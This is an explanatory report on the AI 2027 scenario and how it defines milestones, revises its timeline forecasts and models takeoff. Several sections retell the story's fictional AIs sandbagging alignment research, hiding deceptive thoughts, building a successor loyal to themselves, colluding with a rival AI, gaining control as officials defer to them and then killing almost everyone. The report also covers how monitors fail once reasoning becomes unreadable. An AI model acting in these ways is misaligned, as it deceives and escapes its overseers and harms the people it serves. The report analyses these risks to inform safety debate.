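# AI 2027's Timeline Revisions and the Risk of Misaligned AI Takeover

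## What AI 2027 forecast and how to read its dates

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story that forecasts how artificial intelligence could develop from mid-2025 to about 2030. Five authors published it online on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit led by one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, an AI company automates its programming, then its research, and within about a year has a system far more capable than any human. The reader then chooses between two endings. In one, the company races ahead with AI systems whose goals nobody at the company intended, and those systems take control of the world. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and changes how it builds AI, and humans stay in charge.

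Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024. His 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, anticipated American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was finishing computer science degrees at Harvard. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, volunteered to rewrite the others' drafts to make them enjoyable to read.

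Many people read AI 2027. The New York Times covered it the day it came out, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended it, and US Vice President JD Vance reportedly read it. But more people knew the title than read the text, and many took it as a firm prediction for 2027. Its authors moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again during 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Whether this is a return to the original forecast depends on which events the original dates referred to.

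### A story with forecasts behind it

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said that they aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027* and were not recommending the events they described. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. The text draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

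AI 2027 tells such a specific story that its details are unlikely to come true. On AXRP's episode *50*, a 2026 podcast interview about the scenario, Lifland said that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the big questions (timing, misalignment, government involvement). The smaller details had to be concrete, so each was improbable on its own. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs end up with in the story. The team is also less confident about later parts of the scenario. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the group starts its tabletop exercises in April 2027 because that is the last point in the scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction.

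Five separate forecasts accompany the story, and AI Futures Project's *Research* page sets out what each one is for:

- The compute forecast covers computing power. It supports the story's claims that by 2027 companies train AIs with 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and run hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants internally.
- The timelines forecast estimates when AI will fully automate coding.
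- The takeoff forecast estimates how long the step from there to superintelligence takes.
- The AI goals forecast weighs what such systems would end up wanting, and why that might differ from what their developers intended.
- The security forecast explains why the authors expect China to steal a leading American model.

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, credited these supplements with turning a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to debate. This fairly describes the argument, but it describes less accurately how the team arrived at the plot. Lifland told AXRP that the team used the compute figures directly in the story and wrote out hypotheses about AI goals before picking one. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. They influenced the spacing of the milestones but mainly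 explained the reasoning behind dates already in the draft. A mistake in the timelines forecast therefore weakens the published case for 2027, but the year came from Kokotajlo's judgement in early 2024.

### The milestones

Each date refers to a milestone, and the authors have changed the milestones over time. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defined the superhuman coder, the headline milestone in April 2025. That December, the rebuilt forecasting model, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), replaced it with the automated coder. *AI Futures Model* also provides the current tests for the later stages. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results.

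| Milestone | Plain meaning | Working test |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | AI that does any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply | On 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer |
| Automated coder (AC) | The company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | On 5% of the compute and with no human coders, work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI |
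| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | AI that a company would prefer, on its own, to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | An AC that also, on 1% of the compute, equals the research taste of a staff made up entirely of top researchers |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months' preparation, it could automate 95% of US remote jobs, though not all at once |
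| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

In AI 2027's revised timelines, a date for AGI (artificial general intelligence) now means a date for TED-AI, though other people use the term AGI in many senses.

A superhuman coder (SC) is a much higher bar than an automated coder (AC). A company with 1,000 research engineers has an SC if it can run 30,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer, which in raw labour equals 900,000 copies of that engineer. It has an AC once its agents can match the output of the 1,000 engineers it already employs. AC therefore arrives no later than SC on any given path of progress, and probably some time before.

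Dates for SC and AC are therefore not interchangeable. When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median for SC was 2028. A year later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put his median for AC in mid-2028. Although both medians fall in 2028, the second forecast implies slower progress because AC is the easier milestone.

The definition of SAR changed while its name stayed the same, which makes the change easier to miss. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) required AI as good as the best human researcher, 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many copies. In December 2025, AI Futures Project dropped the speed and copy requirements and kept the skill requirement. The SAR that appears in the story in August 2027 is therefore a more demanding milestone than the one the authors expected, as of November 2026, to arrive during 2027.

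### Most likely year, median and the forecaster's own view

A forecaster's mode is the single most likely year for a milestone. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The two usually differ for AI timelines because the distribution is skewed toward later dates. A milestone can arrive only a few years sooner than expected, but it can arrive decades later. Here is an invented forecast with that shape, made in early 2026.

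| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 10% | 67% |
| 2031 | 8% | 75% |
| 2032 or later | 25%, spread thinly over decades | 100% |

The mode is 2027, since no other year has as much as 20%. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Someone with this forecast could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 70% chance that the milestone arrives later. The median can also change without the mode changing. If five points moved from 2028 and five from 2029 into the long tail, the median would slip to 2030 and the mode would still be 2027.

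The real forecasts are also skewed toward later dates. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2026, four years before the median, to beyond 2050, more than twenty years after it.

That 2030 forecast was his all-things-considered view, which he reached by adjusting the results of his two models. Their medians were 2027 and 2028. He chose a later date partly because the models might be flawed or incomplete, and partly because other ways of estimating pointed to longer timelines. Lifland and Jurkovic published both model and adjusted forecasts side by side, along with an all-things-considered median of 2033 from three professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Adjustments can also make a forecast earlier. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AC was about a year and a half later than his model's, but his median for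 TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model left out ways in which AI would speed up chip-making and the wider economy.

The April 2025 forecasts for a superhuman coder also assume no large catastrophe, no serious disruption to supply chains and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. They estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive under those conditions, which is a little different from predicting when one will arrive.

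Newspapers mixed up several of these figures when the December 2025 model came out. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian, The Independent and others had compared the old mode with the new model's output. That output came from setting every input to Lifland's median, but the articles presented it as Kokotajlo's forecast. The authors had lengthened their timelines, but this comparison exaggerates the change. They conceded that they had not shown their old medians very prominently.

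### Why the title says 2027

When work on the first draft began in January 2024, lead author Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, which matched the story. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved his median to 2028. He said the main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the size of the gap between scoring well on a research benchmark and doing the real job.

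The scenario kept its 2027 date because, as Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode (the year he thought most likely) and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander and other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, and Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning roughly that the team saw an 80% chance of events moving more slowly.

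None of this was secret at the time, since Alexander's post, published with the scenario, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the title gave only the mode, and the foreword did not explain that the authors' medians had been later until they added a paragraph in November 2025. One more sentence near the top could have prevented much of the later confusion.

### Date, speed and outcome

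AI 2027 makes separate claims about date, speed and outcome, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others. The date is when AI takes over coding, which is March 2027 in the story. The speed is how fast AI improves after that. The outcome is whether the resulting systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and whether they then gain control.

To forecast takeoff speed, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and estimated how long superintelligence would take from there. Their median was about a year, which gives April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. The scenario puts superintelligence in December 2027, somewhat ahead of that median. The wide interval shows how uncertain they were. A reader could accept the March 2027 date for the superhuman coder and still expect superintelligence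 to take decades longer.

However, early arrival of full coding automation would be some evidence of a fast takeoff. Lifland explained on AXRP that if it comes early, it must have needed relatively little computing power and algorithmic progress, and getting from there to superintelligence probably takes relatively little too.

Whether superintelligence is aligned is a separate question from when it arrives, as AI 2027's two endings show. They share a history up to a decision late in 2027, and both lead to superintelligence. The AIs are misaligned in the race ending but turn out to be aligned in the other, after a slowdown of only a few months. Lifland acknowledged that the good ending involves luck, since the company in the story cannot be confident that its fix has worked. The team tried to write a version that would still work if alignment needed a longer slowdown, but could not make it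 realistic. The authors thought the race ending more likely. Their reasons concern how training shapes an AI's goals and how governments and companies behave under pressure. Knowing when superintelligence will arrive would not settle either question.

Takeover and extinction are also distinct. A misaligned takeover has happened once AI systems with unintended goals have lasting control over humanity's future, whether or not anyone dies. In the race ending, the AIs effectively run everything by 2030, though humans still nominally approve decisions. The AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon only after that. Lifland described the bioweapon as one mechanism the team had picked for the story. He thought the result was already overdetermined by then because everyone had come to defer to the AIs.

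When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028, and in the scenario's ending where humanity dies, that happens in 2030. Inc. magazine nevertheless ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027" about him.

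## How automated AI research leads to takeover in the scenario

The takeover in AI 2027 begins with the commercial strategy of a fictional American company, OpenBrain. It concentrates on AI systems that are good at AI research, because each improvement helps the company make the next one sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and they placed its competitors three to nine months behind. By late 2027, its AI systems do most of the company's research, including designing their own successors, so a misaligned system can shape its successor to suit its own goals.

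### From coding assistants to automated research

AI 2027 tracks the first part of the story with the AI R&D progress multiplier, now called software R&D uplift. It measures how many times faster AI software research goes at a given moment because of AI help. With an uplift of 1.5, a week of work with AI produces as much progress on algorithms as a week and a half without it. Only about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms, and the rest comes from more computing power. An uplift of 10 therefore speeds up overall AI progress about fivefold.

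| Date in the story | OpenBrain's leading system | Uplift | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Solves well-specified coding problems under close human management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Nearly matches top experts at building and running experiments |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Superhuman coder |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Does most of the research, with the best humans still adding some judgement |
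| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Better at AI research than any human |

The early gains matter because they bring the later ones forward. AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI would help before coding was fully automated, which is largely why its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the April 2025 model had.

The Timelines Forecast defends the March 2027 date for a superhuman coder by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In the scenario, two technical advances help Agent-3 reach that level. The first is a training loop in which OpenBrain gets better answers than usual from a model by letting it think for a long time or running many copies at once. OpenBrain then trains a new model to reach those answers quickly, and repeats the process. The second advance lets the model reason in long lists of numbers instead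 of written text. A fragment of text carries about 17 bits of information, while the model's internal state holds thousands of numbers, so the model can pass far more from one step of its reasoning to the next. But the engineers can no longer follow that reasoning by reading it, which becomes important later.

OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder at 30 times human speed. This speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because experiments still take time and computing power and Agent-3 still has weak research taste. OpenBrain therefore uses the extra coding labour to build exercises that train research skills, such as one that gives a thousand copies a few hundred chips and an open research problem. By June, most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful.

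China's leading AI company in the story, DeepCent, has good researchers but too few chips, and in mid-2026 it is about six months behind OpenBrain. In February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage. By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, with half its computing power and an uplift of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. From then on, anyone at OpenBrain who proposes a pause has to explain what happens if China does not pause too.

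### How a century of research fits into a year

The takeoff forecast supports the story's pace after March 2027. AI Futures Project summarises the method as estimating how long humans alone would need to reach the next milestone, estimating how much AI speeds up the work, and repeating this for the milestone after that. "Humans alone" means OpenBrain's researchers working with a fixed stock of chips and no help from the new AI. In an AXRP interview, Lifland gave the example, from memory, of a step that would take humans three years. If AI makes the work go five times as fast, the step takes three-fifths of a year.

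The published figures are different, and the uplift also rises during each step as the AI improves. The forecast also includes a milestone called the superintelligent AI researcher. Its lead over the company's best human researcher is roughly twice that person's lead over the company's median researcher.

| Step | Human-only work (median) | Uplift at start and end | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
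| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Take the first step. Four years of human work at a constant uplift of 5 would take 0.8 years, and at a constant 25 it would take 0.16 years. The real answer lies between them. Kokotajlo and Lifland had the uplift grow exponentially from one value to the other, so each successive year of human work goes by faster:

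| Portion of the work | Uplift during that portion | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First human-year | 5 to 7.5 | 2.0 months |
| Second human-year | 7.5 to 11 | 1.3 months |
| Third human-year | 11 to 17 | 0.9 months |
| Fourth human-year | 17 to 25 | 0.6 months |

The step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher therefore takes (4 ÷ 5) × (1 − 5/25) ÷ ln(25/5) = 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 1.61 = 0.4 years, or 4.8 months. AI 2027 also gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the step takes no time. Including that possibility lowers the median to roughly 0.3 years, the published figure. Counting from March 2027, the superhuman AI researcher would arrive in July, while the scenario has it arriving in August.

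The same formula reproduces the medians for the other two steps. The three medians sum to about nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is about a year because each step has a long tail of slow outcomes, and one slow step is enough to delay the whole sequence.

The inputs to this calculation are rough estimates. The four human-years for the first step combine several guesses about what a superhuman coder would still lack. Humans might take two years if it only needed new training exercises, or five if it needed much more computing power or a scientific advance. To get the starting uplift of 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times faster, then estimated how much this would help a company that still had to wait for its experiments. They multiplied the gains from focusing chips on one project at a time, running smaller experiments and catching bugs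 early, and got 5.8. The same method gave an uplift of 417 for a superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high and chose 25, which two other methods based on small surveys supported.

The 19 human-years for the second step come from assuming that each equal jump in skill requires the same percentage increase in all the research done so far, so returns diminish. AI 2027 assumes that it would take 10 years of research to automate the company's median researcher and 5 more to reach a superhuman AI researcher, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next jump is twice as large, so the total must grow by 1.5 twice, from 15 years to almost 34, a difference of 19. The 5 years is a guess, and if it were 10, the same calculation would give 60 human-years. This step would then take over eleven months instead of under four, nearly doubling the length of the takeoff.

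*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* adds up the human-only estimates and gets well over a century of work, which the forecast compresses into about a year. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits how much a process can gain from speeding up only part of it. By this argument, if a tenth of researchers' time goes on something that AI cannot accelerate, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the forecast itself that an AI with better research taste could pick experiments that are twice as informative, which would double progress even if every experiment took as long as before. This is a good reply to the strict version of the objection, but it makes their forecast depend heavily on how far research taste can improve beyond the human level, which nobody has measured. Their main evidence was a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked,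 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that better taste alone would make a company of top researchers 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland extended this ratio beyond the human range to get the uplift of 250.

The takeoff forecast also implied that returns to research diminish more slowly than Tom Davidson, who had published an influential model of takeoff in 2023, estimated. In his framework, each doubling of all the research done so far produces a certain number of doublings in the value of AI labour. When that number is above 1, progress keeps accelerating, and when it is below 1, the acceleration dies out. The forecast implied a value of about 4, while Davidson's latest estimate at the time was 1.2, much closer to the threshold. In December 2025 the forecast was updated with a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

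### How the AIs' goals go wrong

In the scenario, the AIs' goals go wrong because of how OpenBrain trains them, not because takeoff is fast. A document called the Spec describes the goals and rules the AIs should follow, but OpenBrain cannot write these into a model directly. It can only reward behaviour that looks right and then test whether the model has adopted the Spec. A model that has only learned to satisfy its graders can pass the same tests.

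Kokotajlo and colleagues describe AI models that become less aligned from Agent-2 to Agent-4. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, though it flatters its users and repeats OpenBrain's official positions. Agent-3 is misaligned but does not scheme. It aims to produce work that looks good to OpenBrain, and that work is usually, but not always, good. Agent-4, which has had far more training on difficult tasks, works against the company.

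Agent-4 becomes misaligned because most of its training rewards success at hard tasks and only a small part rewards honesty. On all but a narrow range of questions with checkable answers, the graders cannot tell honest answers from convincing ones, so they reward both. Agent-4 ends up with whatever dispositions scored best. AI 2027 acknowledges the risk of anthropomorphising, but describes Agent-4 as liking success and AI progress and treating other requirements as annoying constraints, much as a chief executive might view regulations.

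This account draws on the AI goals forecast, which lists hypotheses about what advanced AIs would want and gives arguments for each. According to the forecast, the research literature has no consensus on the question. Several of the hypotheses describe successful alignment, and the team disagreed about which of these to expect. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo thought an aligned AI would follow the Spec, while he himself thought it more likely to adopt the goals its developers had intended.

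In the hypothesis the team chose for the story, the AI starts with competing drives. As it becomes more capable, it reflects on how to reconcile them, somewhat as people do when they think about ethics, and comes to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge, resources and influence. Lifland called predicting alignment one of the hardest parts of the project. The team had no calculation comparable to the one for takeoff, and misalignment was their median expectation before they started. The goals forecast therefore shows that the story's version of misalignment is possible, but is much weaker evidence that it is likely.

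OpenBrain plans to align Agent-3, verify that this has worked, and then use Agent-3 to help align its successor. The alignment partly succeeds and the verification is inconclusive, but the company goes on to the last step anyway. About ten specialists work on alignment, and humans need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. Weaker AIs do much of the monitoring, but they understand less and less of what they monitor.

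### The vote and the race ending

In September 2027, OpenBrain's tests suggest that Agent-4 has been holding back on alignment research, and tools for examining its internal states keep finding thoughts about deception and takeover that its tasks don't explain. Each result could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but the company's leaders point out that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain is lucky to get any warning, since Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it very plausible that a real company would never notice such behaviour.

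An employee leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times in October. After a public outcry, the government sets up a joint committee with the company to decide what to do. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would change the outcome.

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the cause. Agent-4 then does most of the work of designing its successor, Agent-5, and builds it to protect Agent-4's interests rather than follow the Spec. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why Agent-4 should succeed at this when alignment had proved so hard for humans. Lifland agreed that if alignment is hard for humans, it is probably hard for Agent-4 too. But he estimated that Agent-4 could put at least a thousand times as much thought into the problem,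 and he noted that in the story it also slows down other research to gain time.

Unlike the AIs in many older takeover stories, Agent-4 never tries to escape from its company's computers. Lifland argues that the leading companies own most of the world's advanced chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the ones that stayed. An AI that stays and seems trustworthy can expect first the company and then the government to give it more and more responsibility. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that an AI might still try to escape if it could not align its successor, or if it expected little punishment for being caught.

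OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027, and by December senior officials are relying on it for advice. AI 2027 calls December probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. There has been no violence and no single event that a newspaper would report as a takeover, and the economy is booming. Officials have handed over their decisions one at a time, because Agent-5's advice is better than anyone else's and refusing it might give China an advantage.

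The physical build-up follows through 2028, as the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI directs the construction of factories and robots. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. Each country's AI encourages its government to arm against the other. In 2029, the two AIs propose a peace deal under which both countries will replace their systems with a jointly designed successor that is supposed to serve everyone. But DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, so the successor serves the two AIs instead of the countries.

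In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone because people obstruct further construction. Filan asked why a superintelligence would wait more than two years. Lifland answered that it loses very little by waiting and wants to be certain it can survive without human labour. He added that the team had not thought very hard about the exact timing.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, making its alignment team about five times as large. The researchers question the copies separately and get contradictory answers, which persuades the leadership to shut Agent-4 down.

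OpenBrain then builds a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in written English. Safer-1 is still misaligned because its training is much the same, but the researchers can read its reasoning, so they would quickly notice if it started to plot, and they can see how its goals are wrong. Research slows considerably, since Safer-1 provides an uplift of 20, while Agent-4 had reached 70. The researchers try many training methods, read the results, and by January 2028 have Safer-2, which is aligned. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending.

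The slowdown also erases OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. To compensate, the US government shuts down the AGI projects of five other American companies and sells OpenBrain most of their chips, which gives OpenBrain half of the world's AI computing power. China's AI remains misaligned. It makes a secret bargain with the American AI and receives a share of the resources in space.

The good outcome takes a lot of luck. The researchers find a working alignment method in about two months. By the time they reach superintelligence, they can no longer follow the research, and AIs have written most of the safety evidence. AI 2027 says the team has one chance to get it right. The outcome also depends on rival companies giving up their chips without a legal fight, and on none of the few people in charge using the AI to seize power. Lifland told AXRP that the geopolitics had made a longer slowdown hard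 to write. He also doubted that this ending was entirely good, since a small committee ends up with enormous power.

### Which links depend on date, speed or rivalry

The story combines an early date, a fast takeoff, a close race and misaligned AI. Each of them contributes something different to the outcome.

| Link in the story | The year 2027 | Fast takeoff | Close race | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
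| AI automates AI research | Not needed | Not needed, but may result | Not needed | Not needed |
| China steals a leading model | Not needed | Not needed | Becomes closer as a result | Not needed |
| Misalignment outgrows supervision | Not needed | Makes it more likely | Makes it more likely | Needed |
| The committee votes to continue | Not needed | Makes a pause more costly | Provides the main argument | Prompts the vote |
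| AI gains lasting control | Not needed | Leaves less time to react | Encourages reliance on AI | Needed |
| AI kills almost everyone | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, along with a reason to kill |

No step in the scenario requires the year to be 2027. If OpenBrain automated its coding in 2032 with the same training methods and a rival two months behind, the committee would face the same choice. But other conditions would probably differ at a later date. Kokotajlo and colleagues would expect a longer takeoff. Security, alignment research and China's supply of chips could also change in the meantime, and not all of those changes would be helpful.

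The speed of takeoff matters most between the first warning and the handover of power. Agent-4 makes algorithmic progress 50 times faster, so a two-month pause gives up as much progress as humans alone would make in more than eight years. Even a short pause would therefore look like giving up the lead if a rival keeps going. The safety team also has to evaluate new systems faster than it can understand the old ones. AI 2027 says that events in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower than in its story. A year of the story would then take five years, long enough for a presidential election and much more alignment research.

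A slow takeoff would not be safe by default. Graders who reward convincing answers over honest ones create the same problem at any takeoff speed, and governments could come to depend on a misaligned AI over ten years instead of a few months. Lifland described slower takeoffs as plausible but less pressing, because people would have time to address them later. This is reasonable as long as clear warnings come and people act on them.

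The race with China is the main argument for continuing to use Agent-4, and without the race the safety team's case would be much easier to make. Filan questioned a related assumption that one American company would be clearly ahead of the others. Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI had seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024. He said the field looked closer by the time they published, but changing this would have meant rewriting the whole story. He now thinks a close race between several companies is more likely, and that the team could have foreseen it because computing power was not very concentrated.

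Lifland expected that having several leading companies would reduce some risks and increase others. The companies would probably release their best models sooner, so the public would know more about what AI could do. No single company would have as much power, and aligned AIs at one company could help watch for misaligned AIs at others. But each company would be racing the others as well as China. Lifland was also unsure that the companies would stay close in capability. In a fast takeoff, a company with a two-month lead could get far more value out of each chip and might buy chips from its competitors, and a government might rely on a single company. If every company's AI were misaligned, he thought the AIs would probably cooperate with each other, though he was unsure. Having more companies therefore makes Agent-5's particular route to control less likely, but it does not rule out a takeover.

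Misalignment is the only necessary condition for an AI takeover, but it is not sufficient. In the slowdown ending, the race continues, but humans keep control because the American AI is aligned. Safer-1 is misaligned but does no harm, because people can read its reasoning and have not yet put it in charge of anything important. AI 2027 says the first AIs to automate research might still reason in mostly honest, readable English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the whole story more optimistic.

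## How the April 2025 model reached a superhuman coder by 2027

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, and the rest of the scenario depends on it. To estimate when a real company would have one, Lifland and Jurkovic built two simulations. The time-horizon model extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on a test of research engineering, then adds time for what the test leaves out. With Lifland's inputs, the median date was August 2027 in the first model and December 2028 in the second. With Jurkovic's, both medians fell in 2027.

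Many of the inputs were judgements based on little data. The most important one in the time-horizon model was about the shape of the trend.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures an AI's time horizon with tasks that it has also timed skilled humans doing. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds, on average, at 80% of the tasks that take humans an hour. When AI 2027 came out, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. From 2024 onward they had doubled every three and a half months, but only a few data points supported the faster figure.

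Lifland and Jurkovic estimated what horizon a superhuman coder would need and how long the trend would take to get there. They added a few months for making the AI cheap and fast enough to meet the definition. They subtracted about a month because companies may have better models internally than the public ones METR tests. Finally, they shortened the total to account for AI helping researchers along the way.

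| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes, with no uncertainty | Same |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same |
| Extra time for cost and speed | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same |
| Lead of internal over public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same |
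| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) |

The ranges are 80% intervals, and the horizons are measured in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. Most inputs follow lognormal distributions, in which the median is the geometric mean of the ends of the interval. Lifland's median of ten years, for example, is the geometric mean of one month and 1,200 years. The simulation draws a value for each input, calculates a date, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of dates.

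The two forecasters disagreed most about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought an AI that could do six-month projects fairly consistently could automate a company's coding. He raised the requirement to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and because the people METR timed were competent but not always experts and had little experience with the code. On problems in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it. Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers would score a time horizon of only about 90 minutes. An AI might therefore outperform people at many coding tasks long before its measured horizon reached years.

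### Doublings that get shorter

Lifland and Jurkovic also had to decide whether the doubling time would stay constant. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which it does, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to subexponential growth, in which each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%, in the same order. The weights Lifland recalled on AXRP in August 2026 match those in the published supplement.

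The main argument for shorter doublings was that long tasks all draw on the same general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes. For a person, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one day to two. Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure whether this applied to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. Lifland told AXRP that he had leaned toward superexponential growth, but he knew of little empirical support for it and other people disagreed, so he gave the two options similar weight. He chose the 10% as a rough figure that seemed about right, and the April simulation used it as a fixed value.

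The choice makes a large difference. Suppose that the horizon is 15 minutes in April 2025 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. With constant doublings, *n* doublings take 4.5 × *n* months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, they take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total approaches 45 months without exceeding it. On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite in January 2029.

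| Doublings | Time horizon | Date if doublings stay constant | Date if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | February 2027 | October 2026 |
| 10 | About 1.5 months | January 2029 | September 2027 |
| 16 | About 8 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 20 | About 130 years | October 2032 | July 2028 |
| 30 | About 134,000 years | July 2036 | November 2028 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | January 2029 |

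These dates leave out the allowance for AI's help with research and the small adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased models.

The required horizon matters much less when each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic's threshold takes ten doublings to reach and Lifland's takes a little over sixteen. That difference adds less than eight months, compared with more than two years if every doubling took the same time. But the rate of shrinkage matters a great deal. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the horizon would not become infinite until October 2032, whereas at 15% it would do so in October 2027.

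Both versions then reach a superhuman coder sooner because AI increasingly speeds up algorithmic progress along the way. With Lifland's median inputs, the published method roughly halves the remaining time, although the code overstated this effect. The superhuman coder then arrives around the end of 2026 if each doubling is shorter than the last, and around the middle of 2028 if all doublings take equally long. The simulation's median is August 2027, between those two dates, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. Its most likely year is 2026, slightly earlier than in the scenario.

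### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put significantly more weight on the benchmarks-and-gaps model. That model separately estimates each factor that METR's tasks leave out, whereas the time-horizon model accounts for them together by raising the required horizon.

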